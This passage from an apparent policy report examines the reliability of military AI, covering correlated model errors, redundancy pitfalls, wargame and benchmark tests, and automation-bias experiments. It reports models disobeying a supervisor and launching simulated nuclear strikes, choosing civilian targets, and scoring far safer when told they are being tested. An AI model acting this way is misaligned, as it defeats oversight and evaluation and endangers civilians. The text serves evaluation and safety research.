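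In 1986, Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of this assumption. They gave students at two American universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile program, which had to read radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and wrote 27 programs. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of a trusted reference program.

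Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more failed on the same case 1,255 times. Independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have done so only about 126 times. The gap was too large to be chance. The test statistic was 100.51, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99 percent confidence. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times, compared with about two times if their failures had been independent.

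The students worked separately but made the same mistakes because the same parts of the problem were hard. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. Comparing cosines is correct in pure mathematics but can give the wrong answer on a computer that rounds its numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. About half of all the faults involved more than one program.

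The experiment used students and one small problem, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. Voting could still have helped. In more than nine out of ten cases with a failure, only one program failed, and the others would have outvoted it. No more than eight programs ever failed at once, so a vote of all 27 would have been right every time, though few projects could afford 27 versions. Some supporters of the method criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined only one aspect of the method, the claim that the versions fail independently.

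Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions of a program again because language models make each version cheap to write. But if one model writes all the versions, a misunderstanding in that model could appear in all of them.

### One language model checking another

A headquarters that doesn't fully trust a language model may use a second one to check its work. This helps only if the second model catches the first one's mistakes.

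*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often different models make the same mistake. It uses the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and those of 349 models to about 12,000 questions from another. For each pair of models, it counts how often the two chose the same wrong answer among the questions both got wrong.

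| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Helm, 71 models | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace, 349 models | 42% | 13% |

Suppose two models translate 1,000 intercepted messages and both mistranslate the same 40. If they make the same mistake in 60 percent of those, comparing the translations will flag 16 of the 40, and the other 24 will look confirmed. An officer may trust those 24 more than if only one model had translated them. The 60 percent comes from multiple-choice tests, so the rate for translation could be quite different. There are many more ways to be wrong in free text, but an ambiguous phrase could still lead both models to the same error.

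Buying the models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, shared more errors. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of those mistakes are shared.

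The case for adding a second model is weaker when the models share more of their errors. Suppose two older models each err 5 percent of the time and share a tenth of their errors. By the beta-factor formula, both fail on 0.7 percent of tasks. Two newer models each err only 1 percent of the time but share half of their errors, so both fail on 0.5 percent. Each model's error rate is four-fifths lower, but the rate at which both fail is less than a third lower. The newer pair is still safer, but most of its safety comes from the first model.

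A vote among many models has similar limits. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the votes did not reliably show which one. Shared errors may not fully explain the vote's lower accuracy, since the weakest model's answers counted as much as the best model's.

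Flawed tests also account for some of the measured agreement. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models answered incorrectly. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same answer. Some of the models' unanimous "mistakes" were flaws in the test. Errors in the answer key make models look more alike than they are, though they seem unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 42 and 13 percent.

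Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges of other models' answers. The judges overrated weaker models, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too. They underrated stronger models, because they marked right answers as wrong on questions they would have got wrong themselves. An army that uses an old, thoroughly tested model to check a new, stronger one should therefore expect many false objections, while an army that uses the new model to check the old one should expect it to approve some errors that both models make.

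Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement. If two models translate a message differently, at least one of them may well be wrong, and a linguist should look at the original. If they agree, the linguist should still check a random sample. For tasks that involve the physical world, a different source of evidence is better than a second model. Two models that examine the same photograph can both mistake an inflatable decoy for a launcher, whereas a sensor that detects engine heat may distinguish the decoy from a real launcher. The Future of Life Institute's brief proposes training redundant algorithms on different datasets. This addresses one cause of shared errors, but Knight and Leveson's results with students suggest that hard cases would still be hard for both algorithms.

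### When extra safeguards add risk

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that redundancy can make a system more dangerous. American officials had rushed to put more guards around nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Sagan warned that this could backfire for three reasons that apply well beyond guards.

First, an extra component can cause a common-mode error, a fault that disables the other components too. Sagan gives the example of aircraft engines, reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. An additional engine can keep the plane flying if the others stop, but it can also explode and destroy them. Sagan assumed that 40 percent of engine failures were of this catastrophic kind. If each engine has a 10 percent chance of failing (an invented figure), a plane with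 one engine is lost 10 percent of the time. With two engines the figure falls to 8.2 percent, but with three it rises to 11.5 percent. In a command network, every additional AI system also gives attackers another way in. A compromised back-up that can send data to the other systems could cause the failure it was meant to prevent.

Second, people may shirk when they know that others are checking the same thing. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of Genesis, a NASA spacecraft that crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had helped review it. Norman suspects that the error survived partly because there were so many reviewers, although nobody can know whether ten would have found it. If five officers must sign a target list, each might assume that the other four have checked it carefully.

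Third, people may overcompensate for redundancy by taking more risks because they feel safer. Sagan explained the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 this way. A joint in the shuttle's booster rocket had two rubber seals, called O-rings, so that the second would hold if the first leaked. On the night before the launch, engineers worried that cold weather would stiffen the first seal. Four senior managers at the company that made the booster supported a delay, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. The cold stiffened both seals. The sociologist Diane Vaughan emphasised that the managers followed NASA's rules for accepting risk, while others blamed pressure to launch on time. Sagan's account has the advantage of explaining why the managers changed their minds that night.

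A headquarters that adds an AI check could let more false reports through if it also cuts the time for human review. Suppose an officer who has six minutes to check a warning misses one false report in fifty. The headquarters adds a second model that catches half of all false reports, then cuts the officer's time to two minutes. The officer now misses one in ten of the false reports the model didn't catch. Of every 100 false reports, five now get through instead of two.

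Sagan's critics mostly accept that these problems can happen, but disagree about how often. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thinks that Sagan overemphasised the pitfalls. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed that the shirking argument depends heavily on how quickly guards become less effective as more are added. In Sagan's model, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are together 84 percent effective, but six are useless. If each extra guard instead lowered everyone's effectiveness by 5 percent of its current value, five guards would together be about 99 percent effective. Neither Bunn nor Sagan had data to show which assumption was right.

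Bunn also pointed out that larger groups make some protections possible. Nuclear forces require two people to be present wherever one disloyal person could cause a catastrophe, and a very small team may not be able to spare two people. He wanted independent teams to run mock attacks on facilities with guard forces of different sizes. A military could run a similar test with AI by hiding false targets in a list and comparing how many one officer finds with how many three officers find when each knows about the others.

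*How a System Backfires* simulated all three of Sagan's mechanisms. In the simulation, common-mode errors made security worse as the number of guards grew, and shirking exaggerated the effect. Overcompensation did no damage by itself but left the system vulnerable to common-mode errors, much as at the Challenger launch. Because the model was built on Sagan's own hypotheses, it is evidence about how the mechanisms interact, but not about how strong they are in practice.

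Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, objected instead that redundancy had little relevance to guarding nuclear sites, and preferred to assess the whole risk. According to Ghaffarzadegan, Apostolakis doubted that extra guards were redundant at all, because one guard might not be able to do the job alone. It is also worth asking whether a human who checks an AI could do its job alone. An officer who sees only a model's summary, and cannot open the sensor data behind it, cannot do the model's job and so isn't a back-up for it.

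### Defence in depth

Reactor engineers already had an answer to some of Sagan's worries, called defence in depth. The NRC has defined it in many ways over the years. One version calls for several levels of defence, so that broken equipment and human error do not seriously endanger the public. Some levels prevent an accident, others contain it, and others limit the harm to people nearby. A level that limits harm is still useful when all the levels meant to prevent the accident have failed for the same reason.

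A strike chain can have such layers too. Testing the classifier prevents some errors, and a radar check catches others. A smaller bomb limits the harm if both fail. If a crew can cancel the order until the last minute, everyone has longer to notice a mistake. A land-based nuclear missile lacks that last layer, so its earlier layers have to be much better.

Layers of protection also decay, and officials may not notice how much protection they have lost. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Plato's Perspective on Nuclear Power Plant Problems* criticises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for judging one faulty barrier at a time and assuming the others were sound. Suppose three independent barriers each fail 1 time in 100, so the chance that all three fail together is 1 in a million. If one weakens and fails 1 time in 10, that chance rises to 1 in 100,000, which an official might accept for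 a few months. If three officials each accept the same weakening in a different barrier, it rises to 1 in 1,000. In a military headquarters, one official might accept a late software update, another a radar under repair, and a third a night shift with half its staff.

Saltini and Pan want defence in depth for nuclear command, but they describe early reactor regulators' reliance on it alone as "suboptimal". The layers need to go where the calculated risk is highest. Otherwise a government could add a fourth back-up to its message routing while leaving one tired officer as the only check on a false warning.

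Saltini also thinks AI is most beneficial in narrow functions designed with redundancy and oversight, so that the larger system keeps working if the AI fails. Narrow tasks are easier to back up because other equipment can do or check them. A radar can confirm a missile track, and a receipt can confirm that a message arrived, but no instrument can confirm a model's advice on how an enemy leader would respond to a strike. A second model could offer another opinion, but it might have been trained on the same texts.

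Building in redundancy from the start also addresses part of Sagan's argument. Engineers can keep the back-up on separate power and data links, and commanders can set a minimum time for the human check before anyone gets used to a faster pace. Rules can't fully prevent overcompensation, though. An officer who has watched two systems agree a thousand times will probably look less closely at the next alert, whatever the manual requires.

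### Keeping the fallback usable

A fallback to human work depends on the skill of the people who would have to do it. Saltini warns that AI may work so quickly that operators become "mere observers" of its decisions. Someone who spends two years approving a model's labels gets little practice at finding launchers in unmarked pictures, and recruits who join after the model is introduced may never have learned how.

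Suppose the AI is unavailable on 1 occasion in 100, and trained staff fail at the manual task 1 time in 100. If these failures are independent, the task goes undone once in 10,000 occasions. If the staff lose their skills and fail 1 time in 5, it goes undone once in 500, even though the AI is as reliable as before and the organisation chart still shows the same back-up.

The failures are also unlikely to be independent in wartime. A cyberattack that takes down the AI may also take down the digital maps and message systems that the staff would use instead, just when they are busiest. Replacing several separate systems with one product, as the Pentagon has done with Maven, can make this worse by removing older tools that people still knew how to use.

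A human fallback can also fail because there are too few people. If a model sorts 1,000 pictures an hour and the remaining analysts can sort 200, four out of five pictures will go unseen after a breakdown, even if the analysts make no mistakes. Armies often adopt such systems to reduce staff, and that reduction can weaken the fallback.

Regular exercises with the AI switched off would slow both problems. They should come without warning and last long enough for a backlog to build up, and someone should record the errors and the number of pictures left unreviewed. The exercises take time and reduce some of the speed the AI was supposed to provide. But a commander who knows that the analysts can handle only 200 pictures an hour can at least decide in advance which 200 to look at first.

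## Tests of AI models on military tasks

Switching the AI off shows a commander what the analysts can do without it, but measuring the model's abilities requires separate tests. Since 2024, researchers have tested language models on the law of war, battlefield plans and simulated nuclear crises. Performance, reliability and transparency each need a different kind of test.

### What a test can measure

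Performance is easiest to measure when questions have known answers. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American military rules. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 scored highest, at 95.4 percent. One question describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians and offers a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive compared with the advantage and the unit takes feasible precautions. The model does not have to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive for this particular target, which a commander would need to know. A high score therefore shows that a model can recognise the rule, but is little evidence of how the model would apply it.

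Reliability tests check whether a model's answers stay consistent when a question is repeated or reworded. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) let models answer in their own words and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. For most of the models, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than the models' built-in randomness did. Some of the recommended courses of action had almost nothing in common. Two officers who describe the same crisis slightly differently could therefore get different advice without knowing it.

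A tester can easily miss a dangerous tendency by asking a question only once. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one out of five answers to the same question. A tester who asks once has an 80 percent chance of missing this, and one who asks five times still has a 33 percent chance. The tester would need to ask 14 times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the threat.

Transparency is harder to test, because a model can give a convincing explanation that has little to do with its answer. An explanation is faithful if it names the facts that affected the answer. Testers can check this by changing one fact at a time. If a model stops recommending a strike when testers delete a line about fuel supplies, but its explanation mentions only civilian safety, the explanation is not faithful. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) did the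 first half of such a test by varying five facts about a possible war and measuring how much each one affected the models' scores. He asked the models only for a score, so there were no explanations to compare with the results. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves an officer less to check.

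### Simulated crises

In the best-known early wargame, language models ran eight invented nations and chose from actions ranging from trade talks to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes (Rivera et al., 2024, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*). All the models escalated at first. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), but most of the models occasionally took violent or even nuclear action. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the escalation followed no predictable pattern, so a commander could not have learned when to distrust the models' advice.

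Two other studies had similar results. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) simulated a crisis between the United States and China and found that models could be more aggressive than the human experts who played it. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 later models and found that better reasoning did not remove the danger. Some models disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes.

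Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026) used longer games that gave the models more opportunity to bluff. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear leaders in 21 two-player games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows how far each model escalated, as a share of its 14 games.

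| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is misleading without the details. Payne's program sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to simulate accidents. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because of such a replacement, although the actions it had chosen were already extreme. Gemini reached all-out war once, and did so deliberately.

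Deadlines mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario. Even so, nuclear warning always comes with a deadline, and a tester who had tried GPT-5.2 only in games without one would have called it passive.

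No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. This would be alarming in an adviser to a president, but these games had a winner, and the models may have been playing to win.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) gives some support to that explanation. League and Dawson gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, and let both sides set their own aims. The players avoided war, even after Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game escalated to nuclear use. They ran each version only a few times and, unlike Payne, let players write their own moves, so they do not claim to know which difference between the two studies mattered.

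The competing explanation is that models learn to escalate from their training data. Rivera and colleagues suggested, but had not tested, that scholars of international relations write more about how nations escalate than about how they calm down. If the problem comes from training, a headquarters needs a different model, but if it comes from the objective, the headquarters can change its instructions. The risk would then depend on the deployment as much as on the model. Both explanations could be true, and nobody has yet run enough games to tell.

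### When a model knows it is being tested

Chupilkin's experiment raises doubts about all of these results. He asked 20 models to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they would be to start a war as a country's leader. The prompt included forecasts of the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost, each either high or low. Every model rated all 32 combinations ten times. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with one added sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values.

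The average score fell from about 21 to 7, and it fell for every model. Without the sentence, the chance of success was the most important factor in the scores of 17 of the 20 models, but with it, civilian deaths were the most important factor for 12. Most of this change happened because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support, rather than more weight to civilian deaths.

This means that a safety test can give a reassuring result because it looks like a safety test. The finding doesn't show that the models were trying to deceive anyone, and Chupilkin doesn't say they were. A person might also answer an exam question more carefully if it contained the word "values". Testers can reduce the problem by writing prompts that resemble ordinary staff work and running each test with and without any sign that it is a test. A large gap between the two results would be a reason for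 caution.

### Benchmarks of foreign and nuclear policy

It is easier to compare models and repeat tests with a benchmark than with a wargame. A benchmark consists of thousands of short, separate questions, while a wargame takes many turns to produce one result. CSIS and the AI company Scale AI have built two benchmarks for international relations.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios about military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also tended to recommend less aggressive actions to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

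The follow-up, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varying which country the model was advising. Each model answered every version five times, for a total of about 380,000 responses. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers.

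This time the models were most restrained when they advised the United States, with a nuclear option in 10 percent of answers, and least restrained when they advised North Korea, with 31 percent. In the earlier benchmark, the models tested were more aggressive when they advised the United States than when they advised China or Russia. The two tests used different models and questions, so their results don't contradict each other, but the first would not have predicted the second. Some differences between countries may reflect national policy rather than bias in the models. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

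A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. On 24 percent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek-V3.2, that share was 42 percent, so if two officers asked it the same question, one might get a nuclear threat and the other a diplomatic note.

A model can be consistent and still unsafe. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same answer all five times on 72 percent of the crisis prompts, far more often than any other model, but it also chose nuclear use most often. Similarly, a classifier could mistake a bus for a launcher every time.

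Touchent found in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. Allies who use the same model in their own languages could therefore get different advice about the same crisis.

Neither benchmark can show which answers are right, because experts disagree about such questions and Jensen and colleagues did not collect human answers for comparison. The fixed answer options can also distort the results. When the nuclear benchmark offered "none of the above" on a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. In the main test, the same models had to choose between cooperating and refusing, so some of their refusals were probably less hostile than they look.

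### Targeting and the law of war

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested whether models choose unlawful targets. In each simulation, one model played all six nations in a 14-turn air war. Each turn, every nation could pick three actions from a list of 30, which included strikes on military sites, sites with both military and civilian uses, and plainly civilian sites such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Drinkall ran 30 simulations for each of three models.

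| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 |

GPT-4o had scored 95.4 percent on the multiple-choice test of military rules, which is compatible with its average of 1.5 civilian strikes per simulation. Each simulation has 252 actions, because six nations take three actions on each of 14 turns. The strikes are therefore about 0.6 percent of GPT-4o's actions, and a model that is right more than 99 percent of the time can still bomb a hospital during a long operation.

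The strikes also came in clusters: after the first strike in a simulation, the model tended to strike again. Only a third of GPT-4o's simulations contained any strikes, but those that did had between four and five on average. For the other two models, the average in simulations with strikes was about five. Multiplying a per-decision error rate by the number of decisions would miss this clustering, just as engineers underestimate failures when they treat redundant systems as independent.

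Expected civilian deaths per strike on civilian or dual-use sites also rose, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall warns that these are rough values for comparing models. He based each one on the average of three historical attacks, without accounting for the time of day, warnings or how many people live nearby. The menu of targets is also artificial, since real targeting software is unlikely to list "refugee camp" as an option. The more likely error in practice is labelling a refugee camp as a military base, which this test could not detect.

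*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, tested nine models on writing battle plans for anonymous scenarios based on 136 real conflicts since 1945. Three language models scored the plans using checklists written by military lawyers. All nine models did worse in cities than in open country. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 0.94 to 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. It respected the law in 92 percent of the cases where a legal limit applied, while Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, did so in 31 percent. Most violations happened because a model failed to recognize that a legal limit applied.

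To fit a model on equipment in the field, engineers often compress it by storing its numbers less precisely. When Li and colleagues compressed Llama-3.2-3B to 4 bits per number, its legal compliance fell from 31 to 7.5 percent. Testing the full model would not have revealed this drop, so a risk assessment needs to test the compressed model separately.

The top rankings are somewhat doubtful because the three judges, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the models tested. Kim and colleagues found that models mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given it themselves. The checklists should limit this bias, which could hardly account for the gap between 92 and 31 percent but could affect a difference of a few points.

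### One model on several tasks

Three of these studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, or its preview version.

| Task | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Advice in a nuclear crisis | No escalation in 58% of answers, the highest of eight models; nuclear use in 1.9%, also the highest | Jensen and colleagues |
| Advice on arms control | Refused to cooperate in 69% of answers | Jensen and colleagues |
| Advice on acquiring nuclear weapons | Against it in 100% of answers | Jensen and colleagues |
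| Battle plans in open country | 0.88 out of 1 | Li and colleagues |
| Battle plans in cities | 0.71 out of 1 | Li and colleagues |
| Respecting legal limits in battle plans | 85% of cases | Li and colleagues |
| Willingness to start a war | 27 out of 100, or almost 0 when told it was being tested | Chupilkin |

A seller could cite real results from this table to call the model the most peaceful of its generation, and a critic could cite others to call it the most dangerous. An average of the seven rows would not help an officer, who needs the result from the test closest to the task at hand. For most military tasks, nobody has published a result from a similar test.

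### What the scores support

The tests are useful for comparing models under the same conditions. If one model bombs civilian sites in two-thirds of simulations and another in one-sixth, a buyer has a reason to prefer the second, even though neither figure predicts what would happen in a war. The tests are also useful for finding failures. A single simulation is enough to show that a model can recommend a strike on a hospital, but the possibility remains even if no such strike occurs in a thousand simulations.

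A real headquarters differs from all of these tests. Its data are late, incomplete and partly secret. Lawyers and intelligence officers may catch a bad recommendation, or may approve it because they trust the software. An enemy may plant false reports in the model's input. A model may also be able to detect from the prompt that it is in a simulation, where nobody dies. Some of these differences make the tests overstate the risk and others make them understate it, so no simple correction will fix the results.

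Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, supports using wargames as stress tests, which look for ways a model can fail, but rejects using them as safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. He would also bar planners from relying on any wargame that uses language models unless the wargame has its own safety case, because a model that referees the game decides what counts as a realistic outcome.

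A model's good score on summaries is weak evidence that it would give good advice on a strike. Everything that belongs in a summary is already in the reports, so a checker can compare the two and mark each invented or missing fact. Advice on a strike depends on facts the reports may not contain, such as who is in the building now, and on a judgement about how many civilian deaths the target justifies. There is no answer key for that judgement, and a model that summarises 300 reports without an error could still give little weight to civilian deaths.

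A translation tool should be tested on intercepted messages that linguists have already translated, with special attention to words that change the meaning of an order, such as "exercise" or "unless". This test will show whether the model makes "we will respond" sound like "we will attack". A bad wargame result is not a reason to reject the tool, because the wargame measures what a model does when it plays a president with nuclear weapons, and a translator never plays that role. The wargame result becomes relevant when an analyst who has just read a translation types "What should we do about this?" into the same window. A military command could prevent that by limiting the tool to translation.

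Factual accuracy also depends on the task. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. When asked about things that do not exist, they invented an answer up to 94 percent of the time. These figures describe the models of 2025 and should not be applied to their successors. The models also had to answer from memory. Summarising a supplied document is much easier, and a unit can measure a model's error rate on that task by checking a sample of summaries against the originals.

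### Criteria for readiness

The Pentagon has long rated new equipment by technology readiness level, a scale from 1, for a basic principle, to 9, for a system proven in operation. A prototype that works in an operational setting reaches level 7. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) point out that an AI system could reach level 7 and still fail on the first input that differs from its training data. They propose five additional criteria.

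| Criterion | What an assessor would look for |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Output that stays within commanders' goals, the law and the rules of engagement |
| Justified confidence | Test results that show how often the system fails, including under stress |
| Governance | Control over versions, monitoring in use and a way to switch the system off |
| Data readiness | Training and test data that suit the mission |
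| Human readiness | Users who have trained with the system and know its limits |

A system must reach a minimum standard on all five criteria. This is better than adding up the scores, because an excellent error rate cannot make up for untrained users. Browne and Bailey also ask whether an error rate, such as 5 percent, is tolerable for the system's role, so the assessment takes account of how the system is deployed. But they don't say what the minimum standards should be, and a programme under pressure could set them at the level its system already meets. Alignment is the hardest criterion to judge. Browne and Bailey suggest that a system might pass if extensive testing finds no violations, but Chupilkin's results show how a model could pass such a test and behave differently afterwards.

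*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) would require a developer to argue in writing, with evidence, that a system will do its job without unacceptable risk "while operating within its defined scope". For a translation tool, the scope might be written messages in two languages. If a headquarters then used the tool to rank targets, the argument would no longer apply, however good the original evidence was. The evidence would also need to be renewed after the system or its surroundings changed. Kapusta and colleagues, several of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, concede that testers often cannot collect enough data to cover every foreseeable situation.

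Either approach needs people to carry it out. Kane and Chaudhry report that in May 2026 the Pentagon went from one to eight approved suppliers of frontier AI on its most classified networks, without a matching increase in staff or equipment for evaluation. They add that NSPM-11 requires AI to be reliable but provides no money for ensuring this and makes no office responsible for it.

Testing even one tool takes considerable work. Suppose a command keeps 300 test questions about strikes, writes each in three different ways and asks each version five times, for a total of 4,500 answers. A new model can produce them in an afternoon. If an officer needs two minutes to judge each answer, the marking takes 150 hours, or almost four working weeks, which is nearly all of the 30 days the Pentagon allows for fielding a new model.

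## Experiments with people who receive AI advice

Many safeguards for military AI end with a person who approves or rejects what the machine recommends. The protection this gives depends on how often that person catches the machine's errors. Suppose a targeting program makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. If the reviewer catches 80 percent of the wrong ones, 10 get through, compared with 30 if the reviewer catches only 40 percent.

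A reviewer's overall accuracy doesn't show this difference. Someone who approves all 1,000 recommendations without reading them is right 95 percent of the time but catches none of the 50 errors. A suspicious reviewer can fail in the opposite way. An officer who catches 40 of the errors but also rejects a tenth of the 950 good recommendations makes 135 rejections, 95 of them mistaken. Psychologists call this failure algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

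Improving the program can let more errors through if it makes the reviewer careless. If developers halve the errors from 50 to 25 but the reviewer now catches only 40 percent of them, 15 get through instead of 10. The improvement helps only if the reviewer still catches more than 60 percent.

### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden.

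After most answers, either an AI or a human analyst gave an opinion, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The survey described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, how often they changed their answers depended on how much they knew about AI, but trust did not steadily rise or fall with knowledge. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant changed an answer.

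| Measure of AI background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (hearing or reading about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience (programming, using AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they know. In their view, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

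Changing an answer can be the right choice, though, since the adviser may be right. Participants who did badly in practice provide better evidence. As their AI background increased, the share of their changes that were improvements rose from around 50 percent, the level expected from blindly following random advice, to nearly 70 percent. Few participants were at the top of the knowledge scale, also, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

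A more serious problem is that most participants could hardly do the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, where tossing a coin would give 2.5. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer the guess to an adviser's opinion, so deferring to the adviser is quite different from a trained analyst overruling her own judgement.

### West Point cadets

A later study used people who were better at the task. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The researchers describe the result as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

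The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could work out the right answer from the picture. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, and civilians 18.2 percent. The uncertainty ranges, 4.4 to 12.1 percent and 15.0 to 21.3 percent, do not overlap.

These figures do not show how many errors would get through, because participants who had already made the same mistake as the AI had no answer to switch. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right and civilians 52 percent. Treating those scores as each group's accuracy without advice gives a rough estimate of what would happen to 50 wrong recommendations.

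| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| The person had already made the same mistake | about 12 | 24 |
| The person was right but switched to the AI's answer | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong recommendations that get through | about 16 | 33 |

On this estimate the cadets catch about two-thirds of the errors and the civilians about one-third. Most of the gap comes from the cadets' greater skill at identifying aircraft, and less from their resistance to bad advice. A headquarters may therefore improve its human check more by teaching analysts to recognise launchers than by warning them about automation bias.

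Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, which includes work with AI, made the cadets less prone to the bias, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The difference could also reflect how the academy selects its students, or the timing of the test, which the cadets took in 2025, three years after the civilians. Once the analysis accounted for who was a cadet, AI background made no measurable difference to how often people followed wrong advice, so the cadets may have done better for some reason other than their knowledge of AI.

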